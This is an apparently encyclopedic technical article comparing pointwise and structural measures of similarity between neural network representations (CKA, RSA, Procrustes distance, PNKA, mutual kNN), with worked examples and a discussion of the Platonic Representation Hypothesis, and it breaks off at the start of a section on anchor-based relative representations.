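# Pointwise and structural measures of similarity between neural representations

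## How two networks' representations can be compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers before producing its output. Researchers call each list a representation of that input. A measure of representational similarity is a formula that scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Machine learning researchers use these measures to find out whether networks with different starting weights, designs or training data end up organising their inputs alike. Neuroscientists apply similar formulas to brain recordings, and psychologists apply them to people's judgments of similarity. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed all three fields in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* and found that work in one often duplicates work in another.

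A pointwise measure scores each input separately, and a researcher may then average the scores. A structural measure compares the whole pattern of relations among the inputs and returns a single number. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on one shared representation of the world. The choice between the two kinds of measure then became contentious because support for the proposal turned out to depend on which measure was used.

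### Why the vectors of two networks do not match up

Researchers usually examine one layer of a network at a time. For each input, every neuron in the layer produces a number called its activation, and the activations of all $d$ neurons form a vector. Stacking the vectors for $n$ inputs gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where row $x_i$ belongs to input $i$. A second network gives a matrix $Y$ for the same inputs in the same order. If one network processes pictures and the other processes text, row $i$ of each matrix comes from one half of a matched pair, such as a picture and its caption.

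Vectors within a single network are easy to compare. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses". The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

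Cosine similarity is not a reliable way to compare vectors from two different networks. The two layers often have different widths, and the cosine between a vector of 512 numbers and a vector of 768 is undefined. Even when the widths match, the seventh neuron of one network has no special connection with the seventh neuron of the other. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a rotation. Suppose the second network's vectors are the first network's, rotated so that each is at right angles to its original direction. In two dimensions, a quarter turn does this. It sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, and the inner product of the two is $-ab + ab = 0$. In any even number of dimensions, one can pair up the coordinates and give each pair a quarter turn. Every input then has a direct cosine of exactly zero, the value one would expect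 from two networks with nothing in common. But the second network holds the same information as the first, since reversing the rotation recovers the original vectors.

The failure also occurs in trained networks. Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and computed the direct cosine between each image's two vectors, one from each network. This cosine did not correlate positively with the share of nearest neighbours the image kept from one network to the other.

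A similarity measure can reasonably ignore rotations because the next layer can undo them. That layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so if someone rotates the representation by $Q$ and replaces $W$ with $Q^\top W$, the network's output stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. The same reasoning applies to any invertible linear map, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, and several older measures ignore all such maps. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure that does this gives the same score to every full-rank representation once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Such a measure also discards the relative size of directions, which they found to be consistent across networks with different starting weights. They argued instead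 for a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

### Comparing relations instead of vectors

Two networks' representations can be compared using an idea that predates deep learning. In 1970, the psychologists Shepard and Chipman described a "second-order isomorphism", in which one compares the relations among a set of objects in one system with the relations among the same objects in another. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described it to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Kornblith and colleagues first score the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, and then compare the two sets of scores.

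The table of scores within one network is its kernel matrix. With the inner product as the measure of similarity,

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j .$$

$K$ is $n \times n$ regardless of layer width, so networks of different widths have kernel matrices of the same shape. Rotating a representation by $Q$ also leaves $K$ unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The two networks in the quarter-turn example therefore have identical kernel matrices, even though their direct cosines are zero.

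One adjustment comes before any comparison. If all the vectors of a network share a large common offset, every entry of $K$ is a large positive number of about the same size, and any two such tables look alike. Centering removes the offset. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the product $X_c = HX$ subtracts from each column of $X$ its mean, and

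$$\tilde K = HKH = X_c X_c^\top .$$

Each entry of $\tilde K$ is the inner product of two inputs' representations after subtracting the mean representation from each. It is positive when the two representations deviate from the mean in similar directions and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. Every row of $\tilde K$ sums to zero. $\tilde L$ denotes the centered kernel matrix of the second network.

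A small invented case makes the formulas concrete. Quanta Magazine imagines two language models that represent the words dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and asks whether both would put "dog" closer to "cat" or to "wolf". Let the two networks have two neurons each, with these vectors, which already have mean zero:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| cat | (1, −2) | (2, 0) |
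| wolf | (2, 0) | (1, −2) |
| jellyfish | (−5, 1) | (−5, 1) |

The two networks differ only in that the cat and wolf have swapped places. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the cat in B, and the jellyfish is far from the others in both. The dog's row of the kernel matrix, in the order of the table, is (5, 0, 4, −9) in A and (5, 4, 0, −9) in B.

### Five measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) treats each centered kernel matrix as one long vector of $n^2$ numbers and takes the cosine between the two:

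$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\|\tilde K\|_F\,\|\tilde L\|_F} = \frac{\|X_c^\top Y_c\|_F^2}{\|X_c^\top X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c^\top Y_c\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form holds for inner-product kernels, the case called linear CKA. It gives the same number from a comparison of neurons in place of inputs, by adding up the squared inner products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. A researcher can also swap the inner product for another kernel, such as a bell-shaped function of distance, and a narrow bell makes CKA attend mainly to close pairs. For the four animals the numerator is 1,191 and the denominator 1,242, so CKA is 0.96.

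Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, starts from dissimilarities. Let $D^X_{ij}$ be the dissimilarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network, for instance their distance or one minus their correlation. RSA lists the $n(n-1)/2$ values above the diagonal of each table and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

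*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value by its rank before correlating, so only the order of the pairs from most to least alike affects the score. Squared distances can be computed from the kernel matrix as $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, so RSA on distances also ignores rotations. (Rotations can affect correlation distance, because it first subtracts each vector's mean across neurons, which a rotation can change.) Swapping cat and wolf changes the rank of four of the six pairs, and RSA with Spearman's correlation on plain distances is 0.54.

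Procrustes distance returns to the vectors themselves, but allows the best possible rotation or reflection before measuring what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \|X_c - Y_c Q\|_F , \qquad Q^\top Q = I .$$

The best $Q$ has a closed form. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of $X_c^\top Y_c$ (the amounts by which that matrix stretches its principal directions), then

$$d^2 = \|X_c\|_F^2 + \|Y_c\|_F^2 - 2\sum_m \sigma_m .$$

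Procrustes distance and linear CKA both use the singular values of the same matrix, but CKA's numerator, $\sum_m \sigma_m^2$, squares them and so gives more weight to the few largest. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) also uses the equivalence between Procrustes distance and the Bures distance, which is a distance between kernel matrices. Procrustes distance is therefore one of the measures that compare relations, although its definition mentions only vectors. The definition also extends to layers of unequal width, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that the result is a true metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

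Unlike CKA, plain Procrustes distance changes if all of one network's vectors double in length. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that is unaffected by such doubling. In the animal example, no rotation improves the fit, and the squared distance, $d^2 = 10$, comes entirely from the cat and the wolf. Gröger and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity by taking $1 - d/\|Y_c\|_F$, which is 0.50 here.

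Pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), the measure of Kolling and colleagues, uses the same two centered kernel matrices as CKA but takes one row at a time:

$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\|\tilde K_{i}\|\ \|\tilde L_{i}\|},$$

where $\tilde K_i$ is row $i$ of $\tilde K$. The row records how input $i$ stands to every input in the set, and PNKA is the cosine between the two networks' versions of that record. It can run from −1 to 1, and it ignores rotation and uniform scaling for the same reasons as CKA. In the example the dog scores 0.87, the cat and the wolf 0.91 each, and the jellyfish 0.99, an average of 0.92. (The journal version of the PNKA work appeared in 2025 under another title, *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity*.)

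Mutual kNN, the choice of Huh and colleagues, discards nearly all of the row. Let $N^X_k(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, leaving out $i$ itself. The score of input $i$ is the share of those neighbours that the second network also places among its closest $k$, and the score of the pair of networks is the average:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}.$$

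Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and $k = 10$. They found each picture's nearest neighbours among the other pictures and each caption's among the other captions. The two lists agree on an item when its picture is in one and its caption is in the other, regardless of order within the top $k$. An item's nearest neighbours depend on which other items are in the set being searched, called the gallery.

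In the four-animal example, the score depends heavily on $k$. With $k = 1$, the two networks disagree on every animal's nearest neighbour, so mutual kNN is 0. With $k = 2$, the dog, the cat and the wolf each have the same two neighbours in both networks, the jellyfish has one of two in common, and the score rises to 0.875. A gallery of four is extremely small, and real scores change far less with $k$, but the researcher still has to choose its value.

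### Three distinctions that often run together

The measures so far give scores from 0 to 0.99 for the same eight vectors. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. They differ in three separate ways: whether the score belongs to one input or to the whole set, whether all inputs affect it or only nearby ones, and whether it depends on which inputs are close (or on their order) or on the sizes of the distances and inner products.

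| Measure | Whose score | Inputs that count | What it compares | Four animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | the set | all | size of inner products | 0.96 |
| RSA (Spearman) | the set | all | rank order of dissimilarities | 0.54 |
| Procrustes distance | the set | all | size of the mismatch after rotation | 0.50 as a similarity |
| PNKA | each input | all | relative size of inner products in a row | 0.87 to 0.99 |
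| Mutual kNN | each input | the $k$ nearest | identity of neighbours | 0 at $k=1$, 0.875 at $k=2$ |

A few of these entries depend on the measure's settings. RSA with Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the dissimilarities rather than their ranks. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel gives more weight to relations between nearby inputs. One could also compute a separate Procrustes residual for each input, though the rotation would still be fitted to the whole set.

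Much of the confusion comes from the word "local", which has two senses. When Kolling and colleagues write that PNKA measures similarity at a local level, they mean that it scores a single input. When Gröger and colleagues call a measure local, they mean that it uses only near neighbours. Mutual kNN is local in both senses and PNKA only in the first. For example, the numerator of the dog's PNKA score is $5\cdot5 + 0\cdot4 + 4\cdot0 + (-9)(-9) = 106$, of which 81 comes from the jellyfish, the input least like the dog, and 25 from the dog's own entry. The cat and the wolf, its nearest neighbours, add nothing. Kolling and colleagues motivate PNKA by the idea that an input represented alike in two networks should keep its nearest neighbours, but the formula has no cut-off, so a distant input with a large negative entry can outweigh several close ones. A high PNKA score therefore means that an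 input keeps its place relative to the whole set, which is weaker evidence about its nearest neighbours than the motivation suggests.

The other frequent confusion is between a measure's scope and what it compares. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that a contrast between mutual kNN and CKA changes both at once, because mutual kNN compares which points are near neighbors, while CKA compares the sizes of similarities across all pairs of points. If the two measures disagree, it is unclear which difference is responsible. The paper therefore proposes a two-by-two grid, with a measure for each combination of scope and what is compared.

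For the cell that covers all inputs and considers only their identities, You et al. use the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins all the inputs with the least total length, and count the links that two networks share. In the animal example, the trees share one link of three, the one between cat and wolf. For the cell that covers nearby inputs and also considers the sizes of distances, they keep the shared neighbours of mutual kNN and give each one a weight that falls as the two networks disagree more about its distance. For the last cell, which covers all inputs and sizes, they apply the same weights to the shared links of the tree. The grid leaves out the first distinction, between a score for each input and a score for the set. RSA also fits the grid awkwardly, because You et al. count it among the measures of numerical relations, but with Spearman's correlation it depends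 only on the order of those relations.

### What the choice means for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces. On this view, pictures and texts are projections of the same world, and models should represent that world more similarly as they grow and learn from more data and tasks.

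Whether two networks count as more alike depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues define alignment as any similarity score between two kernels, and they first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to mutual kNN because they considered CKA too strict. It requires two networks to match on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not be critical. This reason is fair, since the precise distance between unrelated things matters little, but the switch also changes the claim being tested. High CKA would mean that two networks share the overall layout of their inputs, including distances, whereas high mutual kNN means that they tend to have the same few nearest neighbors for each input, even if their layouts are otherwise very different.

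The hypothesis is ambiguous in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models is limited to the neighbour-overlap measure. Others have restated the hypothesis to fit one cell of the grid. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" version, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues argue that networks converge much more on the identity of relations, near and far, than on the size of distances. Comparing a raw CKA of 0.6 with a raw mutual kNN of 0.2 cannot settle the matter, because the two measures give different scores to unrelated representations.

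## The case for comparing the whole structure

On its face, the claim that two networks share a representation means that they arrange all their inputs alike. A researcher who checks only each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a gallery of 1,024 leaves most of that claim untested, because the other thousand or so distances could take any values larger than the distance to the tenth neighbour without changing the result. People who use CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance want a score that also depends on those distances.

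Testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis seems to require a score that compares the whole structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' argument would agree on every distance, which is far more than neighbour overlap can show.

### Distances determine neighbours, but not the reverse

Gröger and colleagues defend the local version of the hypothesis, but they accept that global convergence implies local convergence and that the converse fails. When the match is perfect, linear CKA equals 1 and the two centered kernel matrices are proportional. All the squared distances are then proportional, so every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks for every $k$. Shi and colleagues prove that the table of distances determines the order of all the distances, which determines how each input ranks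 the others, which in turn determines the neighbour sets. In general, none of these steps is reversible.

Suppose one network places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each input keeps its nearest neighbour, and the three distances keep their order, so mutual kNN with $k = 1$ and RSA with Spearman's correlation both give a perfect score. Linear CKA gives 0.90, which makes it more useful to someone who cares whether the third input is an ordinary case or an extreme outlier.

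The implication weakens quickly once the match is imperfect. Suppose no squared distance from an input differs between the networks by more than $\varepsilon$. A neighbour can then move out by at most $\varepsilon$ and a non-neighbour can move in by at most $\varepsilon$, so the neighbour set stays the same if the gap between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th squared distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues note that this gap shrinks as the set of inputs grows, so the guarantee covers fewer inputs. In the four-animal example, the dog's squared distances to the wolf and the cat are 1 and 10 in network A, and 10 and 1 in network B. The gap and $\varepsilon$ are both 9, so the gap is smaller than $2\varepsilon$ and the guarantee fails. This is how CKA can be 0.96 while no animal keeps its nearest neighbour. The neighbours therefore still need to be checked when the structural score is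 high but not perfect.

Comparing exact distances may also be too strict. Lin and Kriegeskorte, in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023), suggest that the overall geometry might vary between people, or between networks with different random starting weights, while inputs that are neighbours in one remain neighbours in the other. A structural measure would then count harmless variation as disagreement. Kornblith and colleagues argued from the opposite observation, that distances between inputs are similar across networks with different starting weights. Their evidence came from networks of the same design, so it does not show whether distances would also be similar between an image model and a language model.

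### Which differences a measure should ignore

Every measure treats some pairs of representations as identical, and Kornblith and colleagues asked which pairs should be treated that way. They mainly criticized canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two networks along which the activations correlate most strongly and averages the correlations. CCA is one of the older measures whose scores don't change when an invertible linear map is applied to either representation.

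The proof that such measures fail, once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, is short. Take the simplest case, in which $X$ and $Y$ are both $n \times n$ and invertible. Set $A = X^{-1}Y$. Then $XA = Y$, so an invertible linear map turns the first representation into the second, whatever the two may be. A measure $s$ that ignores such maps must satisfy

$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

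for every third representation $Z$. It cannot tell $X$ from $Y$. For wider layers, the proof adds extra rows to each matrix until it is square and then uses the same step. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, often have layers this wide, and some have more neurons in a layer than there are examples in the training set.

More inputs would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also objected that applying an invertible linear map to the inputs can change how a network trains. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching some directions changes what the network learns and when. Rotating the inputs has no such effect. If the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, training on rotated activations also gives the same distribution of outcomes.

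A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the separate scale of each neuron ignores all invertible linear maps, so the theorem applies again. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate stretch of each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection. A measure can still ignore uniform scaling safely, because uniform scaling stretches every direction equally.

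The difference between CCA and CKA becomes visible when one writes both in terms of the principal directions of the two representations. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the unit eigenvectors of $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ with nonzero eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, and let $p$ be the smaller layer width. For layers of full rank, the version of CCA that averages squared correlations is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

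CCA and CKA add up the same squared overlaps between directions in the two representations. CCA counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the one with the most variance, while CKA weights each overlap by the variance along both directions, which also makes it sensitive to outliers.

This is a good argument against CCA, but it does not favour structural measures over pointwise ones. Mutual kNN has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues asked for, because rotation and uniform scaling do not change the order of distances, and PNKA has them too.

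### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test. They trained the same network several times from different starting weights, then looked for the layer in one copy that was most similar to a given layer in another. The two layers should be in the same position. They first ran the test on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the output layer left out, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They then ran it on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four points in each of an encoder's 12 sublayers.

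| Measure | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct across the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1 to 98.1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5 to 76.5 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| CCA (two versions) | 1.4 and 10.6 | 85.3 to 95.3 |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9 and 15.1 | 75.9 to 90.8 |
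| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |

SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA that discard or give less weight to low-variance directions. The width of the Gaussian kernel is a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

The results in the first column were striking in 2019 because earlier work with CCA-type measures had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks had little in common. Linear CKA identified the right layer almost every time, while those measures did little better than chance. This result did much to make CKA a standard tool. But on Transformers, shown in the second column, every measure did far better than chance, and the squared version of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The translation test used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in a Transformer layer of that period, so the theorem about wide layers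 did not apply.

The narrowest Gaussian kernel, which makes CKA depend mostly on close pairs, was worse at identifying layers than the wider ones on both kinds of network. This suggests that relations between more distant points help to identify a layer, although a narrow kernel also leaves fewer pairs to work with. The test did not include a neighbour-overlap measure, and it compared only copies of the same design.

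Structural scores can also reveal which layers of a single network add little. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last. They checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little.

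### RSA and CKA are closer than they look

Neuroscientists mostly use RSA and machine learning researchers mostly use CKA, and the two often give different numbers for the same data. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that the difference nearly disappears if RSA includes a centering step. The algebra is short. Collect the squared distances in a table $D$, and let $a$ be the column of diagonal entries $K_{ii}$. Then

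$$D = a\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}a^\top - 2K \quad\Longrightarrow\quad HDH = -2\,HKH = -2\tilde K,$$

because the centering matrix $H$ sends $\mathbf{1}$ to zero. The same holds for the second network. The two factors of $-2$ cancel in a cosine, so the cosine between the centered distance tables is exactly linear CKA. With a Gaussian kernel in place of the inner product, the same steps link CKA to a form of RSA in which large distances level off at a maximum.

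Centering can change the score considerably. Suppose three inputs lie at 1, −1 and 0 on a line in one network, and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both lists are already centered and their inner product is zero, so CKA is zero. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their cosine, the uncentered score, is $18/54$, or one third. Williams found that the uncentered score cannot fall below one third for any arrangement of three points in a plane. He left open whether researchers should always center their distance tables.

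The equivalence does not extend to RSA with rank correlations, which Williams set aside as hard to analyse. In the animal example, Pearson's correlation between the two lists of squared distances is 0.96, about the same as CKA, while Spearman's is only 0.54. For the versions that the equivalence does cover, error bounds derived for CKA apply to centered RSA, and statistical methods built for RSA can carry over to CKA. A study that reports both measures therefore does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

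Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, wanted to cluster large collections of networks. Many clustering methods assume the triangle inequality, which implies that if A and C are both close to B, they cannot be far from each other. Procrustes distance satisfies the inequality, but one minus CKA does not. If CKA is 0.87 between A and B and between B and C, it can be as low as 0.5 between A and C. The distance from A to C is then 0.5, which is more than the $0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26$ obtained by going through B. The angle whose cosine is CKA does satisfy the inequality. One minus mutual kNN also satisfies it when $k$ is fixed, so the property is not unique to structural measures.

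### What the geometry lets a later layer read out

A more practical reason to care about the whole kernel matrix comes from *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Suppose a later layer, or an experimenter, wants to recover a target value $z_i$ for each input as a weighted sum of the neurons. If the objective rewards overlap with the target and penalises large weights, the best weights are proportional to $X_c^\top z$, and the resulting readout is proportional to $X_cX_c^\top z = \tilde K z$. The second network's readout is proportional to $\tilde L z$. The inner product of the two is $z^\top \tilde K \tilde L z$, and its average over random targets with uncorrelated entries of unit variance is

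$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top \tilde K\tilde L z\big] = \mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) = \sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij},$$

which is the numerator of CKA. After normalising, linear CKA is the average agreement between the best readouts of the two networks. Procrustes distance is stricter. A small value guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but close readouts do not in general guarantee a small Procrustes distance.

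This lets us interpret a structural score in terms of how the representations can be used, which is not obviously possible with a list of shared neighbours. However, the average covers every possible labelling of the inputs, including a great many that nobody would want to read out.

### Do structural scores track behaviour?

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested several similarity measures against networks' behaviour. They compared every pair of 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, Transformers and some untrained versions with random weights, mostly at the layer just before the output. Of their 20 image sets, 17 kept familiar categories but altered the pictures, for instance by reducing them to silhouettes or adding noise. The other three posed the new tasks of recognising textures,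 flowers and faces.

To measure behaviour, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' answers on held-out images. They compared the strength of each answer, which classes the classifiers confused, and which images the classifiers labelled correctly. They then tested whether pairs of models with similar representations also behaved alike.

| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
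|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (Kendall's rank correlation) | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a common measure in neuroscience, fits a regression from one network's activations to the other's and scores the predictions on new inputs. Its flexibility probably explains its weak performance, since a regression from a trained network can predict an untrained network's activations quite well.

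Bo and colleagues also measured how well each method separated trained from untrained models. Their statistic, $d'$, is the average similarity among trained models minus the average similarity between trained and untrained ones, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes distance had a $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. CKA and RSA were also among the best measures.

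These are the best numbers in favour of structural measures, but much of the correlation may come from the split between trained and untrained networks, which differ enormously in both representation and behaviour and so are easy to tell apart. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those between starting weights. The behavioural test also relied on linear readouts, and linear CKA is an average agreement between linear readouts, so some of the correlation follows from how the two are defined. A readout that used only a few neurons could produce a different ranking.

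The ranking also depends on what one wants to detect. Soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, separated convolutional networks from Transformers best ($d'$ = 1.61), although the two differed little in behaviour. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) concludes that no single measure captures every aspect of similarity, and reports that a combination of measures recovered known groupings of models and brain areas better than any one alone.

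Behaviour is an imperfect test of representational similarity. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with very similar representations almost always performed alike, but networks with dissimilar representations often did too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that this can happen because changes to a network's weights can alter its internal geometry without changing the function it computes. A low structural score for two networks that behave alike may therefore be correct.

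For the dispute over convergence, the largest gap in the study by Bo and colleagues is that all the models processed images, so the results do not show which measure works best between images and text. The study included mutual kNN, but it was not among the three measures the researchers singled out for tracking behaviour. They also gave each pair of models one representational score per image set, so the study does not show whether a score for a particular image would predict that two models treat that image alike.

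## The case for comparing input by input

An average similarity of 0.925 over 10,000 images could mean that every image scores 0.925, or that 710 images score zero and the rest score 0.996. Anyone replacing one image classifier with another would want to know which is true and which images the new network treats differently, but they can't learn either from a single structural score.

### Where two training runs disagree

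Kolling and colleagues looked for such images in networks that should be as similar as two networks can be. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, with only the random starting weights differing within a pair. They recorded the activations of the layer just before the output for each of the 10,000 test images and averaged their results over three pairs.

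Linear CKA and the average PNKA score were both 0.925. Most images had high PNKA scores, but about 710 scored below 0.85. That threshold is arbitrary, but different networks were more likely to give low-scoring images different labels, and to label them incorrectly. The pattern also held for two other network designs, and for CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, where CKA was only 0.66 to 0.80.

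This is good evidence that PNKA picks out the right images, though it is less surprising because the layer in question feeds directly into the network's final linear step. If one network places an image among the cats and the other among the dogs, they will probably label it differently, and its rows in the two kernel matrices will differ as well. For the wider set of designs, Kolling and colleagues also scaled the scores of agreed and disputed images separately, so their plots show that disputed images score lower, but not how likely a low-scoring image is to be disputed.

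An image can also score low simply because its vector lies close to the mean. PNKA compares only the direction of each image's row, not its length. A vector near the mean has small inner products with all the others, so a small shift in it can change the row's direction a great deal. Some of the 710 images may therefore be ambiguous pictures that both networks place near the mean.

### Unfamiliar images, single neurons and debiased words

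Kolling and colleagues suspected that networks agree about inputs that resemble their training data and disagree about others. They altered 10% of the test images by blurring them, warping them, or adding small changes designed to fool a classifier. In each case, the altered images tended to get lower similarity scores than the untouched ones. The designed changes are the weakest evidence, because the researchers built them to fool one of the two networks being compared, while blurring and warping favour neither.

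The same score can show what a single neuron contributes. Kolling and colleagues removed one neuron at a time from a layer and used PNKA to compare the full layer with the reduced one. Removing a neuron usually lowered the scores most for images from one or two classes. They then picked the 50 neurons most closely tied to birds and trained a linear classifier on only those. It recognised 99% of birds, compared with about 90% for 50 random neurons and 2% for the 50 neurons least tied to birds. Part of the gain may come from labelling too many images as birds, since accuracy over all ten classes fell to 69%. Choosing neurons by how strongly they respond to each class worked about as well, so PNKA was useful here, but the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary.

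The word-embedding experiment is better evidence for comparing input by input. A word embedding gives each word a vector, and these vectors often pick up stereotypes from the training text, such as a link between "nurse" and women. Kolling and colleagues studied three methods meant to remove such links from GloVe, a widely used embedding. GN-GloVe is designed to confine gender information to a few dimensions. GP-GloVe is designed to remove stereotypes while keeping gender in words whose meaning includes it, such as "waitress". The third method combines the two.

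The usual test uses four pairs of words: one that differs in gender by definition (waiter and waitress), one that reflects a stereotype (doctor and nurse), and two with no gender relation. It picks the pair whose difference is closest to the direction from "she" to "he". In a well-debiased embedding, this should be the pair that differs by definition.

| Embedding | Definition pair picked (%) | Stereotype pair picked (%) |
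|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 |
| GP-GloVe | 84.3 | 8.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 |

Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare each word's representation in GN-GloVe with its original version. The words that are gendered by definition had changed most, and the stereotyped words, which the method was meant to change, had changed less. The researchers then measured how far each word extends along the he–she direction and found that GN-GloVe had mainly made words like "waitress" more gendered. That is enough to do well on the test for stereotypes even if "nurse" stays as it was, so GN-GloVe may have removed fewer stereotypes than its near-perfect result suggests.

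PNKA can show that a word has moved, but not in which direction, so the second measurement was necessary. Some movement of the gendered words also results from GN-GloVe's design, which gathers gender information into chosen dimensions. Still, a single score for the whole vocabulary would not have shown that the wrong group of words had changed.

In the 2025 journal version, Kolling et al. focused on fairness. They again found that debiasing can fail to remove bias from stereotyped words, and found the same for sentences. In tables of data about people, methods for group fairness, which aim to treat groups such as men and women equally, changed the representations of a small part of the population and left most people's nearly unchanged. Methods for individual fairness, which aim to treat similar people similarly, changed nearly everyone's. An average over the whole population could easily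 be the same in both cases.

### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

PNKA compares each input with every other input in the set, so adding one input changes every score, and the kernel matrix grows with the square of $n$. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a cheaper description. They choose a fixed set of inputs $a_1, \dots, a_m$, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them:

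$$r_i = \big(\cos(x_i, x_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(x_i, x_{a_m})\big).$$

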